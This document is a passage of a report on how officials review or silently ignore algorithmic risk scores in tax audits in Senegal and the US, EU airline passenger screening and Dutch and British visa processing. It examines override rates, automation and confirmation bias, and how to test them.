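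The score also lacked outside data on most taxpayers, since customs records, government payments and other such sources covered only around 28% of them. In the 2022 analysis, audits selected by the score were more likely than those selected by inspectors to uncover evasion where these records existed, and less likely where they didn't. A small trader who sells for cash may leave no outside record to compare with the tax return, but an inspector who knows the district might notice that the shop is always full.

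Officials' local knowledge doesn't always outperform an algorithm, even within Senegal. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) finds that an algorithm outperformed officials at valuing property in Dakar, and attributes the gap to the officials' limited knowledge rather than collusion. The results probably differ because a building's size and location are much easier to record than a firm's hidden sales.

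Results from other countries also suggest that scores can perform well with better information. The International Growth Centre cites research from Italy in which replacing the least productive 10% of audits with an algorithm's selections raised detected evasion by 38%. In Paraguay, results suggest that a customs algorithm could raise the share of inspections that find fraud from 18% to 73%, with about 70% fewer full inspections. For every 100 full inspections now, customs would carry out about 30 and find about 22 frauds instead of 18. These gains depend on staff carrying out the inspections that the algorithm selects.

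### Why inspectors left audits undone

Differences in firm size don't fully explain why inspectors avoided the cases selected by the score. Inspectors were less likely to start these audits at almost every level of turnover, and according to Brockmeyer's abstract, observable characteristics can't account for the lower completion rate. Inspectors may have been reluctant to do work that someone else had chosen, but they may also have known things about the firms that the data didn't capture, such as that a firm had closed or that its owner had no money left to pay.

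Inspectors may also have had a financial reason to prefer their own choices. The trial's registration lists an inspector's bonus among the financial results of an audit. If the bonus rises with the amount recovered, an inspector with too many files would naturally start with the largest firms. The experiment did not change pay or career incentives, and Bachas and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could put more effort into some cases than others.

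Another possible reason is that the score's cases went to inspectors who lacked the relevant experience. Inspectors in Senegal usually specialise by industry or area, but under the trial's registered design, the researchers assigned the score's desk audits to inspectors at random within each tax office. An inspector who knew the construction trade might therefore have to audit a pharmacy. The audit would take longer and seem less promising, even if the pharmacy had evaded tax.

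A later experiment in Peru suggests that assignment can matter even when staff never choose their own cases. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports that an environmental enforcement agency randomly gave analysts case lists from either their managers or an algorithm. Using the algorithm instead of managers reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. Attachment to their own choices can't explain this, because neither group of analysts chose its cases. A plausible explanation is that managers knew who could handle which case. Suggested completion dates, which the researchers assigned at random, raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points.

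The Senegalese data can't separate reluctance from a poor match or from private knowledge about the firms. Removing the "New methods" label alone wouldn't have been enough, because inspectors would have recognised their own selections. A better test would give each inspector a mixture of the score's cases and cases chosen by colleagues in the same specialism, all with the same label. If the inspector still completed fewer of the score's cases, dislike of the algorithm would be an unlikely explanation.

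### An override without a decision

Inspectors in Senegal could override the risk score by working on something else and never starting the audit. This has the same effect as a supervisor formally rejecting the score, because nobody examines the firm's accounts and the firm pays no additional tax. But an official count of overrides would probably include only the firms that the committee removed from the list. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call that carried the default flag, which at least made the decision visible.

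There could be many such overrides. The registration lists 167 full audits selected by the risk score, including those that the tax authority had also chosen. A completion gap of 17 percentage points across that many cases would mean about 28 fewer completed audits. This gap is a better measure of how much the source of the case mattered than the total number of unfinished audits, because inspectors didn't finish all of their own cases either. However, it also reflects differences between the firms on the two lists.

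Staff also added unplanned audits, which appear in the records for 2018 to 2020. Some may have followed an urgent tip-off, but each one takes up time. An agency that only compares its planned list with its list of formal rejections would miss both these additions and the planned audits that staff dropped without formally rejecting them.

It is hard to know whether inspectors were right to leave a firm alone. In the 2022 analysis, an audit counted as started once the inspector had entered at least one key piece of information, such as a request to the taxpayer. An inspector who spent an hour with the file, found nothing suspicious and decided against an audit might therefore leave the same record as one who never opened it.

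No independent record shows whether the firms that inspectors skipped had evaded tax, whereas the Colorado trial could use hospital records for children whom no caseworker had visited. The random group doesn't fully solve this problem, because inspectors could skip those firms too. If they completed only the random audits that looked promising, the results would overstate evasion among ordinary firms. To measure the inspectors' judgement, the tax authority would have to require audits of a random sample of the skipped cases.

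An accurate score can therefore have little effect if the agency can't or won't act on it. The International Growth Centre describes another case in an Indian state, where models accurately identified "ghost firms", which sell fake invoices for tax deductions, but collections did not rise significantly. Audit teams had too few resources to follow up, and the models relied on signs of fraud that didn't always match what inspectors could legally prove.

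### Adding the reasons to the file

The researchers also tested whether inspectors did better when they knew what the score was based on. They randomly divided the desk audits, including those inspectors had chosen, into three groups. Inspectors received no extra information with the first group of files, the three main risk indicators with the second, and with the third, both the indicators and a spreadsheet of the firm's tax returns and outside records for the previous four years.

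In the 2022 data, the extra information made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not significantly improve audit results. The spreadsheet may have saved inspectors the work of collecting records from several databases. But it would have contained little about firms with few outside records, and warning signs don't prove that tax is missing. The data were also incomplete, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

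Full audits provide another reason to doubt that explanations alone would solve the completion problem. According to the registration, inspectors received the three main reasons for every full audit that the score selected, an explanation that the Dutch childcare benefit officials lacked. Yet inspectors were most reluctant to start these audits, and the explanations did not make them as willing to audit these firms as the ones they chose themselves.

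### From score to examiner in the United States

At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, an employee screens returns with high risk scores, a manager assigns those that remain, and an examiner carries out the audit. Any of them can stop a case. A return that a manager never assigns goes unaudited, as does a Senegalese firm whose file an inspector never opens.

According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the algorithmic part of IRS audit selection has historically been a classification model, which predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported. The examiner can then ask for evidence that wasn't in the return, such as receipts or proof that a child lived with the taxpayer. If the examiner finds nothing to correct, the case is a no-change audit, which is in principle a false positive that passed through scoring, screening and assignment.

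The no-change rate is therefore a useful measure of the burden on people whose returns were in order, but it doesn't show which stage failed. Suppose screeners receive 1,000 returns selected by the score, and half contain errors. If they keep all 500 returns with errors and only 125 of the correct ones, 20% of the audits will end with no change. The rate would be the same if 80% of the score's selections contained errors and the screeners removed nothing. Only a count of the returns that screeners dropped would distinguish the two cases.

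A no-change result can also be wrong, because an examiner who misses hidden income closes the case as if it were a false positive. In mail audits, the opposite mistake of changing a correct return is a particular concern, because the examiner depends on the taxpayer to answer letters and send documents.

The IRS now conducts most audits of individual income tax by mail. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report that it conducted more than 80% of its audits in person in the 1990s, but about 85% by mail in 2023. A face-to-face audit costs the agency an average of $6,418, about eleven times as much as a mail audit, which costs $564. These figures don't include the taxpayer's time. Most audits involving the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low incomes, are done by mail.

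The no-change rate could understate false positives when people don't reply to an audit. Suppose an agency opens 1,000 mail audits and 300 people never reply, so it changes their returns by default. Of the 700 who reply, 210 show that their returns were correct, so the official no-change rate is 21%. If 100 of the people who didn't reply also had correct returns, the true share of false positives is 31%. If a computer both selected the returns and sent the letters, no official would have considered those 100 cases before the deadline passed.

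The outcome a score is designed to predict also affects whom the IRS audits. One return might have an 80% chance of a $500 error and another a 40% chance of a $20,000 error. A model that predicts misreporting would rank the first return higher, while a model that predicts revenue would choose the second because its expected revenue is $8,000 rather than $400. Selecting returns for revenue might seem to lead to more no-change audits.

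*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a research project with the IRS that used masked audit records, found instead that methods that put more emphasis on revenue tended to select more high-income taxpayers and produce fewer no-change audits. This may be partly because the researchers counted adjustments close to zero as no change, so a method that looked for larger errors would produce fewer no-change audits. The result still matters for taxpayers, because an audit that recovers almost nothing burdens them about as much as one that recovers nothing.

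The no-change rate also does not measure evasion by people the IRS never audits. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* finds a mismatch between where the IRS directs its audits and where noncompliance occurs, and reports that the audit rate had fallen most for people earning between $1 million and $5 million.

Random audits can reveal such a mismatch, and the IRS needs their unbiased data to estimate how much tax people underreport overall. Underreporting is part of the gross tax gap, the total from all noncompliance, which *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* puts at about $440 billion a year. Audits chosen for revenue and audits chosen for measurement have traditionally been separate. The research project with the IRS tested a way to combine them, in which an algorithm selects mostly returns likely to yield revenue, with enough random selection to estimate total underreporting.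 This method recovered revenue more efficiently and kept the estimate accurate. In 2022 the researchers said that the IRS was incorporating results from this and related work into its selection methods.

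## Air passenger screening in the European Union

Officials who screen airline passengers often review computer matches between passengers' names and watch lists. They have to work out whether the passenger is the person the police want, which is simpler than examining a taxpayer's accounts for hidden income. They remove a large share of these flags. The computer also flags suspicious patterns of travel, but there is much less evidence on how well officials correct those flags.

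### From the booking to the airport

A passenger name record (PNR) is the information an airline stores about a booking, such as the itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage. Passengers supply most of it themselves, and airlines don't have to verify it. Under the PNR Directive, an EU law from 2016, airlines send these records to a national passenger information unit for flights into and out of the EU. Almost all member states have also chosen to collect them for flights within the EU. The units receive the data 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which accompanied its first review of the directive.

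Each unit can run two automated checks. One compares passengers with databases, such as national watch lists and the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted or missing people and on objects such as identity documents. This check looks for a particular person or document and does not score risk. The other works much like a simple risk score. It uses predetermined criteria, which are rules describing a pattern of travel. A rule might pick out passengers who paid cash for last-minute tickets on a route popular with drug traffickers.

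The directive requires a person to review every match. If an official in the unit confirms it, the unit passes it to the police, customs or another authority, which decides what to do. Officers may arrest the passenger, search a bag, watch the passenger discreetly or do nothing. The official usually has only records to go on, while the officer at the airport can see the passenger, the passport and the luggage.

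### How many flags the review removes

The Commission reports that the computer flagged 0.59% of all passengers in 2019 and that the units passed on 0.11% of all passengers. In 2018, the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%. The table converts these percentages into passenger numbers.

| Per 100,000 passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the computer | 250 | 590 |
| Passed on after review | 40 | 110 |
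| Removed by the review | 210 | 480 |
| *Share of flags removed* | 84% | 81% |

Officials therefore removed about four flags in five. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, the Court of Justice later remarked that the automated analysis falsely identifies five out of six people. That is close to the share of flags removed here, but a removed flag isn't always a false one.

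Some removed flags are mistaken identities, in which a passenger shares a name with someone on a list. Others are correct matches that the unit may not use because the directive covers only terrorism and serious crime. The Schengen Information System also holds alerts for other purposes, and some countries search all of it and leave officials to discard matches that fall outside the directive. In other cases, the record has too little information to identify the passenger, so some of the discarded matches may be correct. One member state told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because confirming them without further details would be too cumbersome and ultimately impossible.

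The Commission also warns that national statistics are not fully standardised and don't support hard quantitative analysis. Its percentages combine the results of database and pattern checks, so they don't show how many flags of each kind officials removed.

### Why patterns are harder to check than names

Suppose the police want a Daniel Weber, born in 1971, for fraud. Another Daniel Weber, born in 1994, books a flight to Vienna, and the computer flags him because the names match. An official who can find his date of birth can clear him in seconds, without judging his behaviour or intentions. Rechecking the name could not correct the computer's error, but the date of birth can because it is independent of the name.

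Suppose instead that a rule selects passengers who fly by a roundabout route, pay cash shortly before departure and carry little luggage for a long stay. A woman who does all of this may be a drug courier, or she may be rushing to visit her sick father. The match is accurate, but nothing in her booking can settle whether she is a courier, whereas a date of birth can settle who Daniel Weber is. This may remain unknown until a customs officer searches her bag.

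Officials can still improve on a pattern match. They can check whether the booking fits the rule, since airline data contain spelling mistakes and email addresses in the field for payment details. They can also look for information the rule didn't use. The Commission describes a passenger whose booking suggested a trip to a terrorist training camp. The passenger's travel history showed many earlier trips to the same place and attempts to conceal the destination, and the authorities later confirmed a link to a violent extremist organisation.

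An official's errors may be correlated with the rule's, because both may rely on the same assumptions about what a criminal traveller looks like. The units base their rules on past investigations and intelligence, and most countries second officers to them from the police and other authorities. If the rule and the reviewer both give too much weight to cash payment, the reviewer will confirm the rule's mistakes.

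*The grand gala of PNR litigations*, a legal commentary, warns that automated processing of PNR data can compound discrimination because it codifies assumptions linking personal characteristics to risks. The directive bans criteria based on race, religion, health and other sensitive characteristics, but a rule about a route or travel agency can still affect mostly one nationality. Serious offenders are also so rare among air passengers that even a fairly accurate rule would flag mostly innocent people.

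### Germany's counts

German figures partly separate the two kinds of match, but the earliest ones should be read with caution. An early press report said that only 277 of 94,098 hits (about 0.3%) had survived manual review. It also described the 277 as passengers for whom the authorities ordered follow-up measures, so that figure may include decisions made after the desk review. The federal government's August 2019 answer to parliament, *Fluggastdatenspeicherung und Übermittlung an das Bundeskriminalamt*, gives neither the 277 nor the 94,098. It reports that by mid-August, police or customs officers had found 514 passengers at the airport and carried out the measures requested in the alerts, including 57 arrests.

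The 277 can't be used to judge how well officials review patterns, because Germany had not yet switched on its pattern check. It also did not begin permanent matching against document alerts until June 2019. The early hits therefore probably came almost entirely from comparisons of names and dates of birth.

Two later answers from the Bundesregierung give fuller counts. *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) covers 2024, and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) covers 2025. The passenger totals include frequent flyers more than once.

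| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| *Share of cases passed on* | 42% | 41% |
| Measures carried out on alerts for people | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests among these measures | 1,525 | 1,556 |

German officials therefore removed about three cases in five, compared with four flags in five in the Commission's figures. Earlier German figures were much closer to the Commission's. For 2023, the Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union* lists 383,778 hits and 68,856 cases passed on, which would suggest that only 18% remained after review.

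One passenger can produce several hits, which officials handle as a single case. The 2023 figures count hits at the first stage and cases at the second, while the 2024 and 2025 figures count cases at both. Much of the apparent change after 2023 probably comes from this difference. The Commission describes its figures as shares of passengers, but if some countries reported hits instead, its totals would exaggerate how many people the review cleared.

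The German federal government doesn't say how many of the cases passed on came from patterns. Pattern cases were so few, though, that the share of database matches officials passed on in 2025 must lie between 39.5%, if they kept every pattern case, and 41.4%, if they dropped them all. The share of pattern cases they passed on could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Patterns are a small part of the German system. In October 2025, it had 83 active patterns, of which 53 came from the Federal Police, 27 from customs and 3 from the Federal Criminal Police Office. They produced about one case for every 38,000 passengers that year.

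### What happened to confirmed cases

About three quarters of the German cases passed on in 2025 seem to concern objects rather than people. The German government counts 76,204 referrals based on object alerts and has no analysis of what officers did with them. If it counted referrals and cases the same way, about 24,200 cases concerned people or patterns. Officers carried out 12,819 measures on alerts for people, so a little over half of those 24,200 cases may have led to a measure.

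The other half weren't necessarily reviewers' mistakes. The MPs who requested the figures point out that many records belong to people who booked a flight but never took it. Officers may also have missed some passengers or found that others were not the people in the alerts. Some cases may have been pattern matches, for which the government gives no results.

A completed measure means that officers found the passenger and confirmed that he or she was the person in the alert. It doesn't prove an offence, and such alerts can also cover witnesses and possible victims. About one in eight measures in 2025 was an arrest. The most common measure was a targeted check, with 5,408 cases, and 2,848 were inquiries into where someone was living. Counting only arrests would therefore understate the review's accuracy, because many correct matches were never meant to lead to one.

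### What the Court of Justice required

In June 2022, the EU's highest court ruled on the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a case referred by Belgium's Constitutional Court. The court left the directive in force but interpreted it narrowly. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), fundamental rights require limiting the powers under the directive to what is strictly necessary.

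The Court required clear and precise rules for the manual review, with objective criteria, so that officials do not discriminate or pass on false matches. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court also wanted consistent practice across countries and reliable records that would let the units monitor themselves. If an official's conclusion differs from the automated result, the official's conclusion must prevail.

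Giving the human result precedence rules out an arrangement like Michigan's, where staff had to apply the same rules as the computer. But an official may still agree with the computer too readily. The records could help detect this, for example if they showed that one official confirmed nearly every pattern match while a colleague dropped most of them. They would not show which official was right unless someone also recorded what officers found at the airport.

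The Court also ruled that the unit may pass on a case only if, after the review, it has something that can give rise to a reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. An official can meet this standard fairly easily by confirming a passenger's name and date of birth against a warrant for a serious offence. For a pattern match, the official has to explain why this particular passenger's behaviour is suspicious, and showing that the booking fits the rule may not be enough.

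Passengers must also be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. If a passenger goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and so must the passenger, except where state security is at risk. According to Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data*, published when he was a member of the European Parliament and a critic of the system, the judgment also bars the use of black-box machine learning to assign risk values to passengers. Such a ban makes it easier for a reviewer to know why the computer flagged someone, which the Dutch childcare benefit officials did not know.

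### Changes since the judgment

Nearly three years later, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, was still calling on countries to amend their laws as soon as possible. Its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) says that units must not pass on a result if the review produces no grounds for reasonable suspicion. It says the same standard should apply before the computer runs, so the facts behind the targeting should be able to justify such a suspicion. It adds that people must be able to understand the criteria officials use in the manual review. A new version from July 2026 changed only a footnote.

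The Board's position puts part of the burden on those who write the patterns, because even a careful reviewer can't do much to fix a rule based on little more than an officer's hunch about cash payments. The Board says an officer's purely subjective expectation is not enough to connect passenger data with serious crime. The offence must also have at least an indirect link to air travel, and officials should check this link again during the individual review.

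The German government reported in 2024 that it had introduced training to meet the Court's stricter requirements for reviewing matches. The MPs who had asked about the changes complained that the government still had not presented the bill it had announced. The government has not published any test of whether the training made officials' decisions more accurate.

The judgment may also have made patterns harder to refine. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the Court cut the storage period for ordinary cases from five years to six months. The Commission had defended five years partly because long-term data help to distinguish normal from suspicious travel and so reduce false positives. Six months of bookings may not cover rare or seasonal threats. In 2025, Germany automatically deleted about 586 million records after six months. Its pattern cases fell by about a third that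 year, but the published figures don't show whether the patterns became more accurate, less useful or narrower.

Better identity data should reduce the other kind of error, false matches. Two EU regulations from 2025 will require airlines to send passport information through a central EU router. The Commission has argued that having a passenger's date of birth would prevent many false matches. The date of birth would help most on flights within the Schengen area, where airlines often don't collect it, but it would not help officials decide whether an unusual route is suspicious. In June 2026, the German government said the router was not yet in operation. Once it is, officials may remove a smaller share of flags simply because the computer makes fewer obvious mistakes.

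### The Commission's case and its critics

The Commission argues that PNR data let police find people they were not already looking for, which a watch list cannot do. It cites a passenger whom officers caught with 4 kilograms of heroin after the booking matched criteria drawn up following the arrest of other drug smugglers. The data also give the police time to prepare. On flights without border checks, they may provide the only warning that a wanted person is travelling.

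These examples show that the system can catch offenders, but not how often it does. National authorities supplied the cases, and the Commission doesn't say how many passengers officers searched for each success. It acknowledges that the effect of PNR data often can't be separated from that of other evidence in an investigation.

The Commission also cites the small percentage of passengers whose data the units pass on as evidence that the system is targeted. A small percentage limits how many people face further checks but, like an override rate, doesn't show whether the units selected the right people.

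EDRi argues that the rate of five false identifications in six is ample evidence that automated analysis is unsuitable for preventing terrorism and serious crime. This argument is stronger for matches based on patterns than for matches based on names. If a passenger is flagged because he shares a name with someone being sought, an official who clears him before he reaches the airport prevents most of the harm, though someone has still had to look at his data. A high rate of removed matches can therefore be a sign that the review is working.

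EDRi also doubts that any police database can meet the Court's requirement to be non-discriminatory, given biased policing. This objection is harder to answer with removal rates. If the police have listed someone because of bias, an official who checks the name and date of birth will confirm that the passenger is the person on the list, and the match will count as correct even though the person should not have been listed.

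Neither side can say how many offenders the system misses. Someone who travels under another person's name and avoids the known patterns passes both checks, and no official sees the record. Police also told the Commission that criminals split their journeys between planes, trains and ferries to hide where they are going. Customs officers could search a random sample of unflagged passengers to estimate how much smuggling the checks miss, but these searches would provide little information about terrorism or fraud.

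Even when the units refer a passenger to the police or other authorities, they may never learn the result. In some countries, these authorities give them little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and long investigations. The German government said in 2019 that it kept no systematic record of whether measures based on PNR data later helped to prevent or prosecute a crime. Officials can often use a date of birth to confirm their decision about a name match, but they can't learn whether a suspicion based on a pattern was justified unless an officer reports what the search or investigation found.

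## Visa and immigration cases in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

An official decides every visa application, and the risk score only sets how closely the official examines it. Officials can therefore, in principle, catch false negatives as well as false positives, unlike in air passenger screening, where no official looks at a passenger whom the computer doesn't flag. But an official who spends five minutes on a low-risk visa application may not notice a forged bank statement.

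### How the Dutch foreign ministry sorts applications

The Dutch foreign ministry handles applications for short stays in the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2023), the ministry's own account, describes two automatic comparisons. The first looks for existing records about the applicant, the applicant's host or an employer in data from earlier visa applications and from the immigration, repatriation, border police and labour inspection services. A match, or hit, might be a record of an earlier overstay, an asylum claim or a forged document.

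The second compares the application with profiles of past applicants. A profile combines at least three of seven characteristics: nationality, gender, age group, marital status, occupation, purpose of travel and place of application. It must mix personal details with details of the application, such as the purpose of travel, so the ministry can't build a profile from nationality, gender and age alone.

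The ministry hired SigmaRed, a Canadian company, to test the model for bias. SigmaRed's *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) sets out the fixed rules that officials wrote for creating the profiles. A group becomes a risk profile if more than 5% of its past applications had hits, or if between 1% and 5% had hits and officials refused more than 16%. Groups with very few hits and refusals become "opportunity" profiles. The ministry creates profiles only for groups with at least 200 applications.

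The system combines the hits and profiles into a score, giving more weight to records about the people involved than to profiles. It then recommends a fast, regular or intensive track. The official sees the track and a short description of any hit, but can't open the underlying records or profiles. This is more information than the Dutch childcare benefit officials had, but it may not be enough to check whether a hit is correct.

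Most applications go on the fast track and only a small share on the intensive one. In SigmaRed's data, the median handling time was 6 days on the fast track, 7 on the regular track and 13 on the intensive track. The official can choose a different track from the one recommended, and makes the final decision after considering the whole file. Officials can refuse a visa only on grounds listed in the EU's Visa Code, which don't include the application's track.

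### The 2023 investigation and the ministry's defence

In 2023, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC published an investigation of the Dutch foreign ministry's visa profiling, based on leaked documents. Lighthouse Reports' *Ethnic Profiling* describes one risk profile for Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo and another for unmarried Nepalese men of about 35 to 40 who wanted to visit as tourists. The ministry's data protection officer had advised it to immediately stop profiling applicants by nationality. The ministry continued, and the Dutch privacy regulator summoned the foreign minister to explain the system (DutchNews, *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling*, 2023). The model was still in use in February 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs* page.

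Lighthouse Reports also found that officials refused 33% of applications on the intensive track, compared with 3.5% on the low-risk track. The ministry says the track relates only to how much work a file needs. It argues that closer handling can help applicants, because an official may interview someone whose papers are incomplete instead of refusing the visa straight away.

In *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the minister also told parliament that the refusal rate on the intensive track had fallen from almost 56% in 2017 to about 33%, and took this as a sign that the profiles weren't driving refusals ever higher. The fall supports that reading, but it could also mean that the system had begun to send less risky applications to the intensive track. It doesn't show how many of the remaining refusals would have happened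 without the label.

SigmaRed was concerned that refusals could help create the risk profiles that lead to more refusals. Suppose 2% of a group's applications have hits and officials refuse 15%. The group has no risk profile, but it gets one if a few strict officials push the refusal rate to 17%, above the 16% threshold. Its applicants may then face closer examination. If that uncovers more grounds for refusal, the rate stays above 16% and the profile remains. The loop can't create a profile for a group with hits on less than 1% of applications, and a group with hits on more than 5% gets one whatever its refusal rate.

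Some hits provide a check on officials' judgement because they record what people did after getting a visa. In the ministry's data, for example, 2.02% of applications from Yemenis had a hit for an asylum claim after a short-stay visa, against 0.17% for other nationalities. But such records can't show which refusals were mistaken.

The same weakness affects SigmaRed's test for bias. Nationalities differed greatly in their share of risk profiles, but after the test divided each group's share by its refusal rate, only the result for Yemenis was disproportionate. This adjustment makes sense if officials refuse the right people. If they were too strict with one nationality, its high refusal rate would make its high share of risk profiles look justified.

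### Does the track change the decision?

In *Bias experiment* (2024), the ministry tested whether the label influenced the decisions of 42 visa officials. Each official decided six invented cases, two labelled fast, two regular and two intensive, and the same case carried different labels for different officials. All 42 approved one case whatever its label, so the ministry left it out. In the other five, officials approved 60% of the cases labelled fast, 68% of the regular ones and 61% of the intensive ones. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.57), and a similar experiment in 2019 had also found no effect.

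The ministry concluded that labels don't influence its officials, but the experiment was too small to establish that. With about 70 decisions per label, the difference in approval rates between the fast and intensive groups has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points, so a label that cut approvals by 10 points could easily have gone undetected. The ministry chose the sample size to detect what it called an average effect of 0.5, but on the usual scale for this kind of test, 0.4 is already large.

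The cases also differed greatly from real files. Officials read a one-page summary with entries such as "sufficient and regular salary" and "no travel history", and were invited to go with their first instinct. They couldn't call an employer, examine a document or interview anyone. A label that has little effect on an official's first reaction to a summary might still lead that official to search a real file for reasons to refuse.

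SigmaRed recommended a more realistic test, in which the ministry would put applications that seemed suitable for approval into a high-risk profile and see whether refusals rose. The minister told parliament that the experiment with invented cases had already met this recommendation.

The ministry also monitors its officials by checking a selection of decisions each week, discussing departures from a benchmark with the staff concerned and following refusal rates on each track. According to the Algorithm Register's *Information Supported Decision* entry, it also compares final decisions with the model's advice to see whether officials are following it blindly. This comparison would reveal an official who refused every intensive application, but would be much less likely to reveal one who looked a little harder for reasons to refuse such applications.

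### Britain's green, amber and red applications

From 2015, Britain's visa service used a "streaming tool" for a similar purpose. The tool rated each application green, amber or red based on a series of yes/no questions. Staff updated it with data on immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions. David Bolt (2017), then the independent inspector of borders and immigration, examined the tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*.

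The table shows visit visa decisions in Croydon in January and February 2017. The minutes assume a working day of about seven hours.

| Colour | Applications | Refused | Daily target per official | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 | Under 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 | 12 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 | 17 minutes |

Istanbul had similar targets, plus a "super green" category for people who had travelled to Britain before and were applying in similar circumstances. The target for these applications was 100 a day, and junior staff could decide them. In November 2016, the average in Istanbul peaked at 137 decisions per official in a day, or just over three minutes each.

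Officials spent less time on green applications, and managers had less reason to check them afterwards. The rules for second checks focused on decisions that contradicted the colour rating, such as refusing a green application or approving a red one. Officials in Croydon made more than 3,600 decisions of those two kinds in the two months. To check them all, each of the five managers in post would have had to review about 18 every working day.

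Managers didn't have to check the roughly 13,000 green applications that officials approved, or the 3,300 red ones they refused, except as part of general quality control. If an official approved a green application with a forged bank statement, or refused a red application from a genuine visitor, quality control would probably miss the mistake. Officials who wanted to avoid a manager's scrutiny also had a reason to follow the colour rating.

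Approving an application rated amber or red could also mean more paperwork. The guidance gave bank statements as an example of documents to keep in these cases. In Croydon, officials had to do the photocopying themselves, and managers said the daily targets did not account for this. Inspectors found too many files without supporting documents, so those decisions could not be checked properly.

### The inspector's concern about confirmation bias

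Bolt warned that the colour could become the decision in practice. He was concerned about confirmation bias, where officials might look for evidence that supported the colour and fail to seek contrary evidence or give it proper weight. This could produce automation bias even if every official believed they had considered the whole file. High daily targets could make it worse, because searching for contrary evidence takes time.

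Managers replied that the tool was a work in progress and that the colour was only an indicator of risk. Some officials said it was usually right but understood that it was only a guide. Officials approved nearly half of the red applications, so they clearly didn't treat red as an instruction to refuse. But when inspectors disputed decisions in sampled files, managers appeared to cite the colour in their defence.

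Bolt recommended that the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, change its checks to account for confirmation bias in approved applications that the streaming tool had rated green. The later report *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (ICIBI) found that the visa service had not systematically compared the quality of decisions before and after it moved work to larger centres. When asked to publish more about the tool, the Home Office warned that unscrupulous people could exploit the information.

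The Home Office suspended the tool in 2020 after legal action by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove, according to the immigration law site EIN. A new routing system replaced it. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (ICIBI), based on visits in winter 2022–23, found that the replacement appeared to comply with equality law.

### Which comparison would show the colour's influence

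Croydon officials refused applications rated red about 14 times as often as those rated green. That alone doesn't prove that the colour influenced them, because a good tool would rate weaker applications red, and officials might have refused the same people without seeing the colours.

The difference could also come from how closely officials checked the applications. Suppose that 10% of green and 10% of red applications contain a forged bank statement. If officials check red applications thoroughly and find 80% of the forgeries, but check green ones quickly and find only 20%, they will refuse 8% of red applications and 2% of green ones. This would happen even though forgeries are equally common in both groups and no official is prejudiced against either colour.

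Statistical adjustment can't fully separate these causes. SigmaRed found that Dutch profiles and visa decisions were still linked after it accounted for characteristics such as age, nationality and occupation. But officials also see information missing from its data, such as whether an applicant has enough money for the trip, so SigmaRed did not conclude that the profiles caused the decisions.

The Dutch ministry argues that officials don't follow the tracks blindly, because their decisions don't always match them. That is true when officials approve two thirds of intensive applications, but the label can still influence their decisions. If they would have refused 25% of these applications without the label and refuse 33% with it, the label leads to 8 more refusals per 100 applicants.

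A better test would randomly change the colour shown on real applications while keeping the checks and the time allowed the same. Any difference in refusals would then come from the colour. To measure the effect of closer examination, the agency could hide the colour and randomly assign quick or thorough checks. A second official, unaware of the colour and the first decision, could review each case before the applicant received an answer. This would protect applicants and help show which decisions were mistaken.

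Researchers can get evidence more easily from accidents and thresholds. Staff in Croydon recalled that when one question was temporarily deleted, some applications that were normally rated green became amber. Comparing their refusal rate with that of similar applications from the weeks before and after would have been informative, as the software fault was in Allegheny County. In the Netherlands, researchers could compare groups just above and below the 16% refusal threshold, since their applicants should be similar but only those above it belong to a risk profile. Both comparisons would measure the combined effect of the label and the extra checks.

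### Reasons for rejecting a recommendation

The Home Office has since used another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to recommend which immigration enforcement case or action a caseworker should consider next. It describes IPIC as a rules-based way of organising work and says a caseworker considers every recommendation on its merits.

The Home Office released redacted manuals for IPIC to the campaign group Privacy International after a long freedom of information dispute. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to these manuals, caseworkers must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but don't have to explain why they accept one. Accepting is therefore easier for a caseworker who is unsure and has a long queue.

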